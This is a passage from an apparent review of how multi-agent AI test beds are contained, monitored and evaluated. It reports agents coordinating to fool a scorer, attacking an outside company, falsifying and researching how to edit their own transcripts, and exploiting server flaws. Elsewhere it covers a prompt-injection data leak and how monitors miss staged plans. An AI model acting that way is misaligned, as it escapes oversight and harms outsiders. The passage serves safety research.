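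Allow-lists protect mainly against leaks. In a note on a web-fetching tool for Claude, Willison (2025) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, telling it to put private data into a web address on the attacker's site and visit it. An agent that can't visit addresses it constructs itself can't leak data this way. But an allow-list does little to limit what an agent does on the sites it can visit. If the list includes a site where anyone can post, the agent can post there too, which is why the AI Village's organisers had to ban comments on GitHub separately.

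Designers may also get a different level of containment from the one they chose, as in the four cases in which a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Nobody had checked that the containment was in place, so the models could get online without breaking out of it.

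### The failures of 2026

The July incident at OpenAI is the best-documented failure of containment in a multi-agent setting, although OpenAI had not meant the setting to be multi-agent. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts.

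On 8 July, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake, and many of these agents noticed one another while looking for ways to cheat. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Much of the work they organised there was aimed at fooling or tampering with the automated scorer. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing answers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so the company could measure the full risk.

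All three boundaries failed. Contact between agents let them work together on the evaluation machinery, and the attack on an outside company grew out of that work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could use the results. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work traceable to it. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board in the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful.

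The incident doesn't show how often agents break out in general, because the tasks were about hacking, some were impossible, and one of the models was unusually persistent. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the account, though the investigators state that no redaction mattered to their conclusions except where noted. The incident is still strong evidence that testing a barrier with one agent at a time is not enough. It also suggests an easy precaution, checking that every task has a legitimate solution before giving it to thousands of agents.

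Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases of four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

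Agents that are allowed online can submit a form on a real website without escaping, so containment depends on controlling what they do there. Stronger isolation might have stopped the agents at OpenAI, but it would not have helped in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it needed limits on particular actions.

### What the laboratories changed

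Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first stage of the company's changes, in August. The company strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also redesigned its network so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

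These measures did not prevent another breach. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

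Since then, OpenAI's frontier models have practised searching and using websites on saved, indexed pages, which the company calls an "offline world". The laboratory itself still has outside connections. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, explains that staff need some of these to run and monitor experiments, so OpenAI has to restrict what the agents can reach through the network.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the barriers continually. They work on a separate copy of the research systems and receive the source code, the settings and information about possible weaknesses. Some tests assume that an agent already controls the machine it runs on and check whether the outer network still contains it. Others check whether isolated agents can send one another messages, since the boundary meant to prevent this was the first to fail in July. The attacks exposed software flaws and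 configuration errors, which staff repaired. These tests reveal only the weaknesses that the attacking model can find, so each new model is a reason to repeat them.

The November document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, combines these barriers with monitoring and a faster way to stop a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the stopping system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the stopping system itself fails. That is much shorter than the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September, but that delay was measured from an alert rather than from a decision. In 35 seconds, 1,200 agents can still do a combined total of nearly 12 hours of work. Halting a model's output also can't recall a message that it has already sent.

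### The price in realism

On a saved copy of a website, no other buyer can take the last laptop, no one answers complaints, and nothing blocks an agent that clicks too fast. Some bad behaviour also can't be observed there. The incidents that led Anthropic to take its evaluations offline involved working forms, fees and access controls. An ordinary saved copy of those websites would have had none of these, so an offline test could miss the behaviour that prompted the change. Builders can add working replicas of such obstacles, but only of those they have thought of. Broken links and stale news may also help an agent recognise that it is in a test.

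Disconnecting the tests only delays the models' contact with live systems. After the research stage, OpenAI's employees use its models for ordinary work, where the models can reach the internet, internal chat and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and first requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. Testing before internal use is sensible, but with the tests disconnected, a model may make its first mistake on a live website during ordinary work instead of in an evaluation.

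There is a reasonable argument for giving experiments limited connections to the outside world. Some real-world conditions that may determine a result are hard to reproduce in a laboratory because they arise from a vast system of people and machines. A few connections could supply these conditions, and what researchers learn might justify the danger if they monitored the agents more closely with each connection they added.

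The most serious objection is that monitoring usually detects an act after it has begun. In September, OpenAI's monitors worked quickly, but the agent still reached an outside service. The risk also often falls on outsiders who gain nothing from the experiment. Researchers cannot assume that agents will be more careful in the real world. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and in the replay of the UK institute's test, clearer evidence did not stop Mythos 5. Monitors also depend on accurate records. In July, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained entries that agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale and to deceive the scorer, not the staff.

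The incidents don't refute the argument for limited contact, because OpenAI had not intended any contact in July and its monitoring at the time did not cover every run that used tools. But they make the monitoring condition much more demanding. For actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a stranger, monitoring has to include approval before the action takes effect. Approval is slow, which removes some of the realism the connection was supposed to add.

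Multi-agent research can often avoid this conflict. Agents work so much faster than people that they will probably spend far more time dealing with one another than with the rest of the world, and a closed test bed can include all of these interactions between agents. The laptop shop hardly needs the internet, because bluffs and secret deals happen between agents that are already inside the test bed. A study of how purchasing agents respond to hostile strangers can recruit the strangers, as *Agents of Chaos* did. Live connections are easiest to justify when a study is about the connection itself, such as how agents handle the failure of a real payment service.

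The Cooperative AI Foundation's safety criterion allows no risk of uncontrolled deployment. No test of frontier agents on connected computers could meet that criterion if it is taken literally. A more practical version would require a test bed's builders to show which boundaries they attacked, how many agents they used, and how capable those agents were.

### A guarantee for robots

Robotics has a stronger form of containment. The Robotarium, which Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues opened at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2017, is a laboratory of small wheeled robots that anyone can use remotely. A user uploads a program, the robots run it, and the user gets the data back. The staff don't know whether an uploaded program will make the robots collide, so a safety filter checks every command before it reaches the wheels.

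The filter uses a number, h, that measures how much room is left before a collision. For two robots, h is the square of the distance between them minus the square of the smallest safe distance. It is positive while they are far enough apart and zero when they are as close as they may get. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate of change of the safety margin h, and γ is a positive constant that sets how conservative the filter is. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. So if h starts out positive and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

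For example, if the smallest safe distance is 10 centimetres and γ is one per second, robots 30 centimetres apart may approach each other at up to about 13 centimetres per second. At 15 centimetres the limit is about 4 centimetres per second, and at 10 centimetres they may not come any closer. If a user's commands satisfy the condition for every pair of robots, the filter passes them on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest set of commands that does. The staff can therefore run the experiment on real robots without having to trust the user or understand the program.

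The guarantee depends on accurate measurements of position and on wheels that respond as the equations predict. The filter also complicates research, because a robot that swerves may be following it rather than the user's program. Researchers therefore need a record of both the original and the altered commands.

No comparable guarantee exists for agents that act through language. Nobody has a formula for h, because no measurement shows how close a message is to causing harm. The same sentence can be a harmless joke to one reader and a threat to another. Even with such a measure, the filter would need to predict how an action changes it, and the effect of an email depends on what its reader does next. Robots also approach unsafe states gradually, which gives the filter time to slow them down, while an agent can go from a harmless state to a serious leak with one message. Finally, the closest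 safe command is easy to define for a wheel but hard to define for a message, since changing a few words of an offer can turn it into a different offer.

Stopping is also a less reliable safeguard for agents than for slow robots, which are usually safe once they stop. An agent that stops halfway through a sale may have taken a student's money without arranging delivery.

Language filters rely on classifiers, which estimate whether a message is harmful and are sometimes wrong. If agents sent 70,000 harmful messages, a classifier that caught 99.9% of them would still let about 70 through, and perhaps more if the agents learned from the ones it blocked. A test bed can give firm guarantees only for quantities that its software fully controls, such as the amount a buyer spends through a shop's payment system, and it does not fully control what buyers' agents write to each other.

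## Monitoring what the agents do

No filter will stop every harmful message between agents, so researchers also need to know what the agents are doing. Monitoring involves four tasks. The test bed's software records each event, and researchers attribute it to an agent and to the principal that agent acts for. Researchers also interpret the pattern that many events form, and if the pattern is dangerous, somebody intervenes in time to prevent harm. Any of these tasks can fail while the others work. For example, a company may have a complete record of an agent's mistake for two months before anyone notices the mistake.

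### Six ordinary events

Suppose the researcher has removed the private channel between the buyers' agents in the laptop shop, but anyone can write on the shop's public question page. The student's agent has already offered €390 for the only laptop. Part of the log might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Firm's | Asks on the question page for advice on setting up this model, and offers €40 for it |
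| 10:03 | Student's | Replies that it knows the model and would gladly advise whoever buys it |
| 10:04 | Student's | Withdraws its offer of €390 |
| 10:05 | Firm's | Offers €310 |
| 10:06 | Seller's | Accepts €310, the only offer left |
| 10:20 | Firm's | Pays the student's agent €40 for advice |

Each of these actions is also found in honest trade, but in this order they look like a payment to a rival for dropping out. The firm gets the laptop for €350 in total, the owner gets €80 less than the student's agent had offered, and the student gets €40 instead of a laptop. A monitor that judged each message separately would probably flag none of them. Anthropic warns more generally that harmless quirks of individual agents may compound into outcomes that nobody wants.

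The explanation may also be innocent. The student may have written to the agent at 10:03 to say that a friend was selling the same model, and the advice may have been real. To decide between the two explanations, the researcher needs to know what the student's agent had read before it withdrew the offer, and the table doesn't include that.

### What to record

A fuller entry for the withdrawal would have seven fields.

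| Field | Entry for the withdrawal | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04:12, by the shop server's clock | The order of events |
| Agent, model version and principal | Student's agent, its exact model version, student 17 | Who acted, and for whom |
| Input seen | The firm's request for advice; nothing new from the student | What the agent could have reacted to |
| Message or tool call | Withdraw the offer of €390 | What the agent tried to do |
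| Result | The shop's software confirmed the withdrawal | Whether it worked |
| Resulting state | One laptop in stock, no open offers | The situation the other agents faced next |
| Prompting event | The firm's request at 10:02 | The chain that led to the action |

The third field makes the innocent explanation much less likely, since the student had sent no new message.

It is easy to leave out what agents read, because a log of sent messages looks complete without it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave several simulated users an agent each and had the agents share things such as a budget or a group food order. Some group orders failed, and preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more of these orders than running them again did. This suggests that some agents had been ordering without reading what the others wrote, which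 a log of sent messages would not show.

The record should include the result and the state because agents' own reports can be wrong. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that played the survival game for 27 hours, until they killed the dragon at its end. One agent's program announced a success without checking, and the agent retracted the false claim two minutes later. Another agent reported that it was returning with twelve units of a vital ingredient, one second after it had burned to death. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. An outsider who read only the chat might have recorded both claims as progress.

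Agents should not be able to alter or bypass the record of their activity. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that met on the unsanctioned message board at OpenAI also researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The recording software therefore has to run outside the agents' machines and cover all their network traffic, not only the official channels.

### Order and influence

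When agents act at the same time, the log can put events in the wrong order. If each machine timestamps events with its own clock, and the student's machine runs three minutes slow, the withdrawal appears to come before the firm's request for advice, and the apparent bribe looks like a coincidence. A single server that handles every message can timestamp them all with one clock. A test bed with many servers has to synchronise their clocks and report the remaining error, because agents can exchange several messages within a second.

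Accurate timestamps show the order of events but not whether one influenced another. A Minecraft player sees its teammates' chat only in the output of the next program it runs. The four players ran 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, or about one program per player every 140 seconds. A message could easily go unread for two minutes, and nothing its recipient did in that time was a response to it. Ten minutes into the game, one player proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another proposed a different plan. The timestamps alone don't show whether the second player disagreed with the first or had not yet seen the proposal. Faldor and colleagues kept every program together with its output, so they can check whether the second player had seen it.

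Causal links make this check routine. The software numbers every message and records with each action the numbers of the messages that were in the agent's context when it acted. The researcher can follow these links back from the €40 payment to list everything that could have influenced it. Some messages on the list may have had no effect, because an agent can ignore a message it has read. To find out whether a particular message mattered, the researcher can restart the agent from the same point without that message, much as Järviniemi and colleagues edited what Mythos 5 knew before they let it continue.

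### A board, a game and a gateway

Recording is easiest when all communication passes through one place. In *Terrarium*, agents communicate through shared boards, where they can add messages but not erase them. *Terrarium* tested this design with planted attacks on ten agents that were scheduling meetings using GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model. When an attacker posted false messages on the boards in three rounds, the group's average score fell from 81.8 to 79.1 out of 100, well within the ordinary variation between runs. A researcher who followed only the score would probably have missed the attack, but the false messages remained on the boards for anyone to read. In another test, an agent revealed private information about a third party despite instructions not to, and the score would not have revealed that either.

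The developers, however, knew where to look because they knew what they had planted. Agents can also communicate through their actions, for instance by choosing a particular meeting time as a signal. Researchers can log these choices because the simulator handles them too, but they might not recognise a signal among hundreds of ordinary bookings.

The Minecraft study kept a wider record and added an agent to check it. The game server logged chat, deaths and achievements, kept every program, and saved the entire game world every five minutes. The Observer, a fifth agent that never played, was instructed to check the players' claims against the record and to report fabricated results and specification gaming, such as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. Researchers could follow the run on a live dashboard and pause or stop it. Neither the Observer nor the researchers, who read a sample of the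 logs, found any specification gaming or safety incidents, and nobody used the stop control.

This is only modest evidence that nothing went wrong. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it may have missed the same problems they did, and Faldor and colleagues do not report testing it with planted violations. Its verdict also depends on what counts as gaming. The players read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, which human players can't see. The instructions allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, but a stricter observer might have flagged this access, which Faldor and colleagues list among the limitations of their result. The players also had a web search tool outside the game. Faldor and colleagues report that no program, chat message or Observer report refers to a web source, but a log of the searches would be more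 direct evidence of whether the players looked up a strategy.

Anthropic has monitored a far larger team in what *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) calls a toy experiment. A thousand agents took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, without a researcher directing them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which had no internet access and connected only to a gateway. The gateway passed on the agent's calls to the model, its changes to the shared code and its queries to a shared database, which the agents used to claim tasks and exchange notes. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed all the actions offline.

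Such a gateway can record everything that agents send each other, and the classifier can block an act that the Minecraft Observer could only have reported. But a classifier that checks one command at a time could miss a plan that several agents carry out in small steps, just as it would miss the sale in the shop. The offline review could find such a plan, but only after the agents had acted on it. All 1,000 agents also worked for the same principal, so the experiment did not test whether monitors can identify whose interests an agent is serving.

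### Moltbook and the attribution problem

In all three systems, the researchers started every agent themselves and knew which was which. Researchers studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not have this advantage. The site opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Accounts there founded a religion, wrote manifestos against humanity and appeared to invent a private language, and many people took this as evidence of emergent machine intelligence.

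The evidence was much weaker than it looked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish what agents posted on their own from what people prompted them to post. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, whose timer wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. A person who tells an agent to post right away breaks this rhythm. Li measured how irregular the posting was with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes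 and 15.6 hours have the same mean but give about 1.7. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. By this measure, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, Moltbook's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

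Most of the support for the method comes from an accidental 44-hour outage of Moltbook. Its operators reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if people watch the irregular accounts closely, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts. Neither the promotional wording of the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts was related to timing. Li concludes that the three signals capture different kinds of human influence, but they would also be unrelated if one of them didn't measure human influence at all.

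Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours may be advertising something for its owner. Moltbook's own checks seem to have missed some people and rejected an AI. People got past them to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account that Moltbook briefly suspended for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI, even though the account had once published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart.

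Some findings about Moltbook hold whether humans or agents wrote the posts. Li reports that four accounts produced 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, and that 93.8% of comments answered a post directly instead of continuing a conversation. Li also cites a Simula Research Laboratory study that found attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions in 2.6% of the content, which endanger any agent that reads them, whoever wrote them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that all accounts were non-human, so it limits its conclusions to text that its scoring scheme labels agent-like.

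Moltbook's size helps very little in learning what agents do when nobody is directing them. About 1,500 accounts, fewer than 3% of those in the data, passed Li's test of autonomy, and some may have passed by mistake. Twenty agents in a test bed could be better evidence, because its builders can give each agent a key that works only from that agent's machine and log every human instruction. Researchers can then look up who prompted a message instead of guessing from its timing.

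People monitoring the agents also need to know whose interests an action affected. In some of the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A log entry that records only that an agent changed a group's dinner order would omit that someone lost their meal, so the entry should also identify the user whose request the agent replaced.

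### More text than people can read

The 1,000 agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote about two billion tokens in just over a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 50 working years to read them all. The Minecraft players exchanged only 229 chat messages, which anyone could read in an hour, but their 2,783 programs would take far longer to read. In a large test bed, AI systems therefore have to do most of the reading.

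Automated review can cover many transcripts. After its models reached the open internet by mistake, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

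In an earlier, smaller search, Anthropic used an AI agent to go through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered only in August while gathering material for METR. One of them contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. A monitor's accuracy on the transcripts it reads does not account for those it never receives, so researchers should also compare the number of transcripts the monitor has read with the number the test bed produced.

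Large monitoring systems usually pass suspicious cases through several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation before people respond. This saves money because the most expensive stages handle few cases, but it compounds errors. If two stages each catch 90% of the real problems that reach them, together they catch 81%. A first stage that looks for web addresses will discard a secret deal between two buyers' agents, so the deal never reaches the later stages.

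A monitor can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose it reads a million messages, 100 of which are part of a secret deal. It catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have about 10,000 alarms to check, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

The number of alarms a monitor raises does not show how many problems it missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI, when describing a monitor for its internal agents, acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the rate of missed problems on open-ended real traffic. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting known events and auditing a random sample of traffic.

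Suppose the shop's researcher inserts 50 invented secret deals into copies of the logs, and the monitor flags 45. Its recall, the share of real events it catches, is 90% for events of that kind. With only 50 planted deals, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If the monitor then finds 90 secret deals in the real logs, and people confirm them, the best estimate is that about 100 took place and the monitor missed 10.

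This estimate applies only to deals that resemble the planted ones. A monitor that catches 45 of 50 messages openly proposing a deal may miss every deal that is spread over six polite messages. The planted events should therefore include sequences involving several agents, and should preferably be written by someone who did not build the monitor. Planting the events in copies of the logs keeps them from influencing the real agents.

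Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, used planted events to test a cheaper kind of monitor, which looks for unusual combinations of numbers such as cost, speed and user complaints instead of reading messages. When agents in simulated workflows drifted from their goals, it raised the alarm after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for a monitor with fixed limits, and it raised false alarms 0.9% of the time, compared with 4.5%. But when set to catch 95% of planted events across all types, it raised false alarms 7.5% of the time. Shukla designed both the monitor and the simulated problems, so the monitor could perform worse on problems that someone else invented. The tests are still a useful model because they measured delay as well as errors.

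A random audit, in which people read a random sample of what the monitor did not flag, can reveal problems that nobody has thought of, which planted events can't. If people read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find two secret deals, a million such conversations probably contain around 2,000. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or up to 3,000 missed deals in a million conversations, so the audit is poor at ruling out rare events. The sample should consist of whole conversations, or even whole worlds, because each of the shop's six events would look fine on its own.

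Both methods can also mislead if the agents notice them. An agent that suspects a test may behave better while people are checking, and a model that discovers in training which thoughts set off the monitor may learn to leave them out.

### Intervening in time

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. A monitor comparing the tip with the model's input could have detected this at once. The police treated the tip as spam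 and did not investigate it, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Faster reading does not always prevent a loss. In the shop, even a perfect monitor would have had little reason to stop the sale at 10:06, because the suspicious payment did not come until 10:20. The monitor could have prevented the loss only if the sale was not yet final, for example because the laptop would not change hands until Friday. The delay before a sale becomes final has to be longer than the time it takes for the pattern to appear, for the monitor to flag it and for somebody to decide what to do.

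A stop button that nobody has pressed is also hard to evaluate. Faldor and colleagues had no cause to use theirs, so their run doesn't show how quickly they would have reacted. Researchers can test this by having a scripted agent start an obvious fraud in a practice world and timing how long staff take to stop it. The log should include every intervention, since pausing one agent changes what the others do.

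### Other people's messages

A record of everything the agents saw includes everything people wrote to them. The student may have told an agent why money is short. If an agent has access to an inbox, the log also contains emails from friends and relatives who have never heard of the experiment. *Terrarium* avoids the problem by using no real user data. Public platforms can't do this, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the possible exposure of real people's data among the concerns researchers and journalists have raised about Moltbook.

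The builders of a test bed with real principals should tell them what is recorded and who may read it. The builders can replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere, though a message may still identify its writer. They can also store the text of each message separately from its time, sender and causal links, so that they can delete the text at a participant's request without losing the record of the events around it.

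Privacy conflicts most directly with the random audit. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor shows people only the interactions it flags, which the company argues limits how much staff need to read. An audit requires people to read conversations the monitor didn't flag. Participants can agree to this beforehand, but their friends and relatives can't. Software could hide these outsiders' messages from the auditors, but the auditors would then miss any problem that only those messages reveal.

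## Measures, controls and independent runs

A complete log of one world shows what the agents did, but not whether they would have done the same under different conditions. Suppose the two buyers' agents in the laptop shop use a private channel to make a secret deal. The channel may have made the deal possible, or the agents might have made the same deal on the public question page without it.

How informative the deal is depends on how likely it would have been if the channel made no difference. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change in belief:

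odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a private channel raises the share of worlds with a secret deal from 40% to 60% or leaves it at 40%. Finding a deal in one world with a channel multiplies the odds that the channel has an effect by 60/40, or 1.5, so the reader's confidence rises only from 50% to 60%. If the researcher runs 20 worlds with a channel and finds deals in 14 of them, the odds grow about 26-fold and confidence reaches 96%.

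The second figure is right only if the researcher decided what counts as a deal before reading the logs and knows how often deals happen without a channel. The worlds with a channel must also not differ from the others in any other way, and no world may influence another.

### Fixing the outcome beforehand

"Secret deal" has several reasonable definitions. A strict one would include only explicit agreements. A looser one would also include any case in which one buyer's agent withdraws and later receives money from the other, and an even looser one would add any sale far below the highest earlier offer. Applied to the same 20 logs, these definitions might yield 3, 9 and 14 deals. A researcher who chooses a definition after seeing the logs can easily pick the one that supports the hypothesis, even without meaning to.

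Testing many measures makes a false positive more likely. If a new rule has no effect and a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The usual remedy is to name one main outcome, define it exactly in writing before the first run, and treat everything else as exploratory. Whoever sorts the logs should also not know which worlds had the change being tested.

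The researcher also has to decide whose benefit to measure. The channel would look like an improvement if the outcome were buyers' total savings, but like a fraud if it were the owner's income.

### What a purchase is worth in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with an unusually exact measure. The team, mostly at Microsoft, gave each customer and each business an agent. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses.

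The agents connect to a central server to register, to ask which actions are available, and to carry out actions. The five actions are searching for businesses, sending a text message, sending a formal proposal with items and prices, paying for a proposal, and fetching new messages. Only customers' agents search and pay, and only businesses' agents make proposals. Because agents ask the server what they may do, a researcher can add refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents. This makes it easy to change one rule and keep the rest.

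The value of a purchase to the customer is

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V is the value to the customer of having the whole need met, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the requested items.

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the plate costs $10.99 on average, V is $21.98. A customer who pays $9.50 at a restaurant that meets every need gains $12.48. If the restaurant has no live music, F is 0 and the customer loses $9.50. The missing music reduces the customer's gain by $21.98, whereas paying $9.50 instead of the average price saves only $1.49. An agent that looks for the lowest price without asking about amenities will therefore score badly.

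The all-or-nothing rule makes scoring simple, but most people would still get some pleasure from a meal without a band. The main outcome is consumer welfare, the sum of U over all completed purchases. It leaves out the businesses' earnings, so a rule that only moved money from restaurants to their customers would count as an improvement.

### Baselines that locate a loss

A score of $400 for a whole market is hard to interpret alone. Bansal and colleagues wrote all the menus, prices and amenities, so they could calculate the best possible score. They also calculated what a customer would get by following a simple rule with only part of the information. For example, suppose three restaurants serve the plate. The first charges $9.50 but has no live music. The other two meet every need and charge $10.50 and $12.00.

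| Baseline | Information used | Restaurant chosen | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice by menu | Menus | Any of the three | $3.99 on average |
| Cheapest by menu | Menus and prices | The first | −$9.50 |
| Random choice by menu and amenities | Menus and amenities | The second or third | $10.73 on average |
| Optimum | Menus, prices and amenities | The second | $11.48 |

An agent that earns about $4 per customer in such a market does no better than somebody who has read only the menus. One that earns about $10.70 has probably found out about the amenities but isn't comparing prices. The two cases need different fixes, and the total score alone isn't enough to tell which one applies.

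Comparing two versions of the search tool further narrows down the cause of a loss. In the realistic version, the agent writes its own query and gets pages of ten businesses, matched by menu. In the "perfect" version, it receives the three best matches for its customer. Any loss that disappears with perfect search came from how the agent found businesses, and the rest came from how it talked to them and chose among them.

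With realistic search, the commercial models beat both baselines that ignored amenities, so their agents must have learned something useful by asking. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum, so most of their loss came from the search. Two of the smaller open models also did well with perfect search but noticeably worse without it. Another, Qwen3-14b, did badly with both kinds of search. Its agents stopped before paying or bought from one business after another, which better search can't fix.

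The method also works in tests that involve no buying. Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent did not know that any of them might lie. The lower baseline gave every report equal weight. The upper baseline ignored the liar as soon as its reports had contradicted those of two other scouts. At high rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The upper baseline shows that the reports contained enough information to do better than 62%, which might pass for a fair result on a hard task if there were no baselines to compare it with.

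### Too much choice, and the first offer

Bansal and colleagues ran each condition five times. Customers did worse when their agents received more search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its usual setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

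Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive early. Early offers matter because the agents accepted the first one they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. The team describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly, but GPT-4.1, when hiring contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

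A preference for first offers is not necessarily a mistake, because accepting the first of three equally good offers saves time and doesn't hurt the customer. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to make the third offer the best one. To test whether this preference explains the losses from longer lists, the researcher could hold back all the offers and deliver them together in random order. Smaller losses would support the explanation, but if the losses didn't shrink, the longer lists may have confused the agents.

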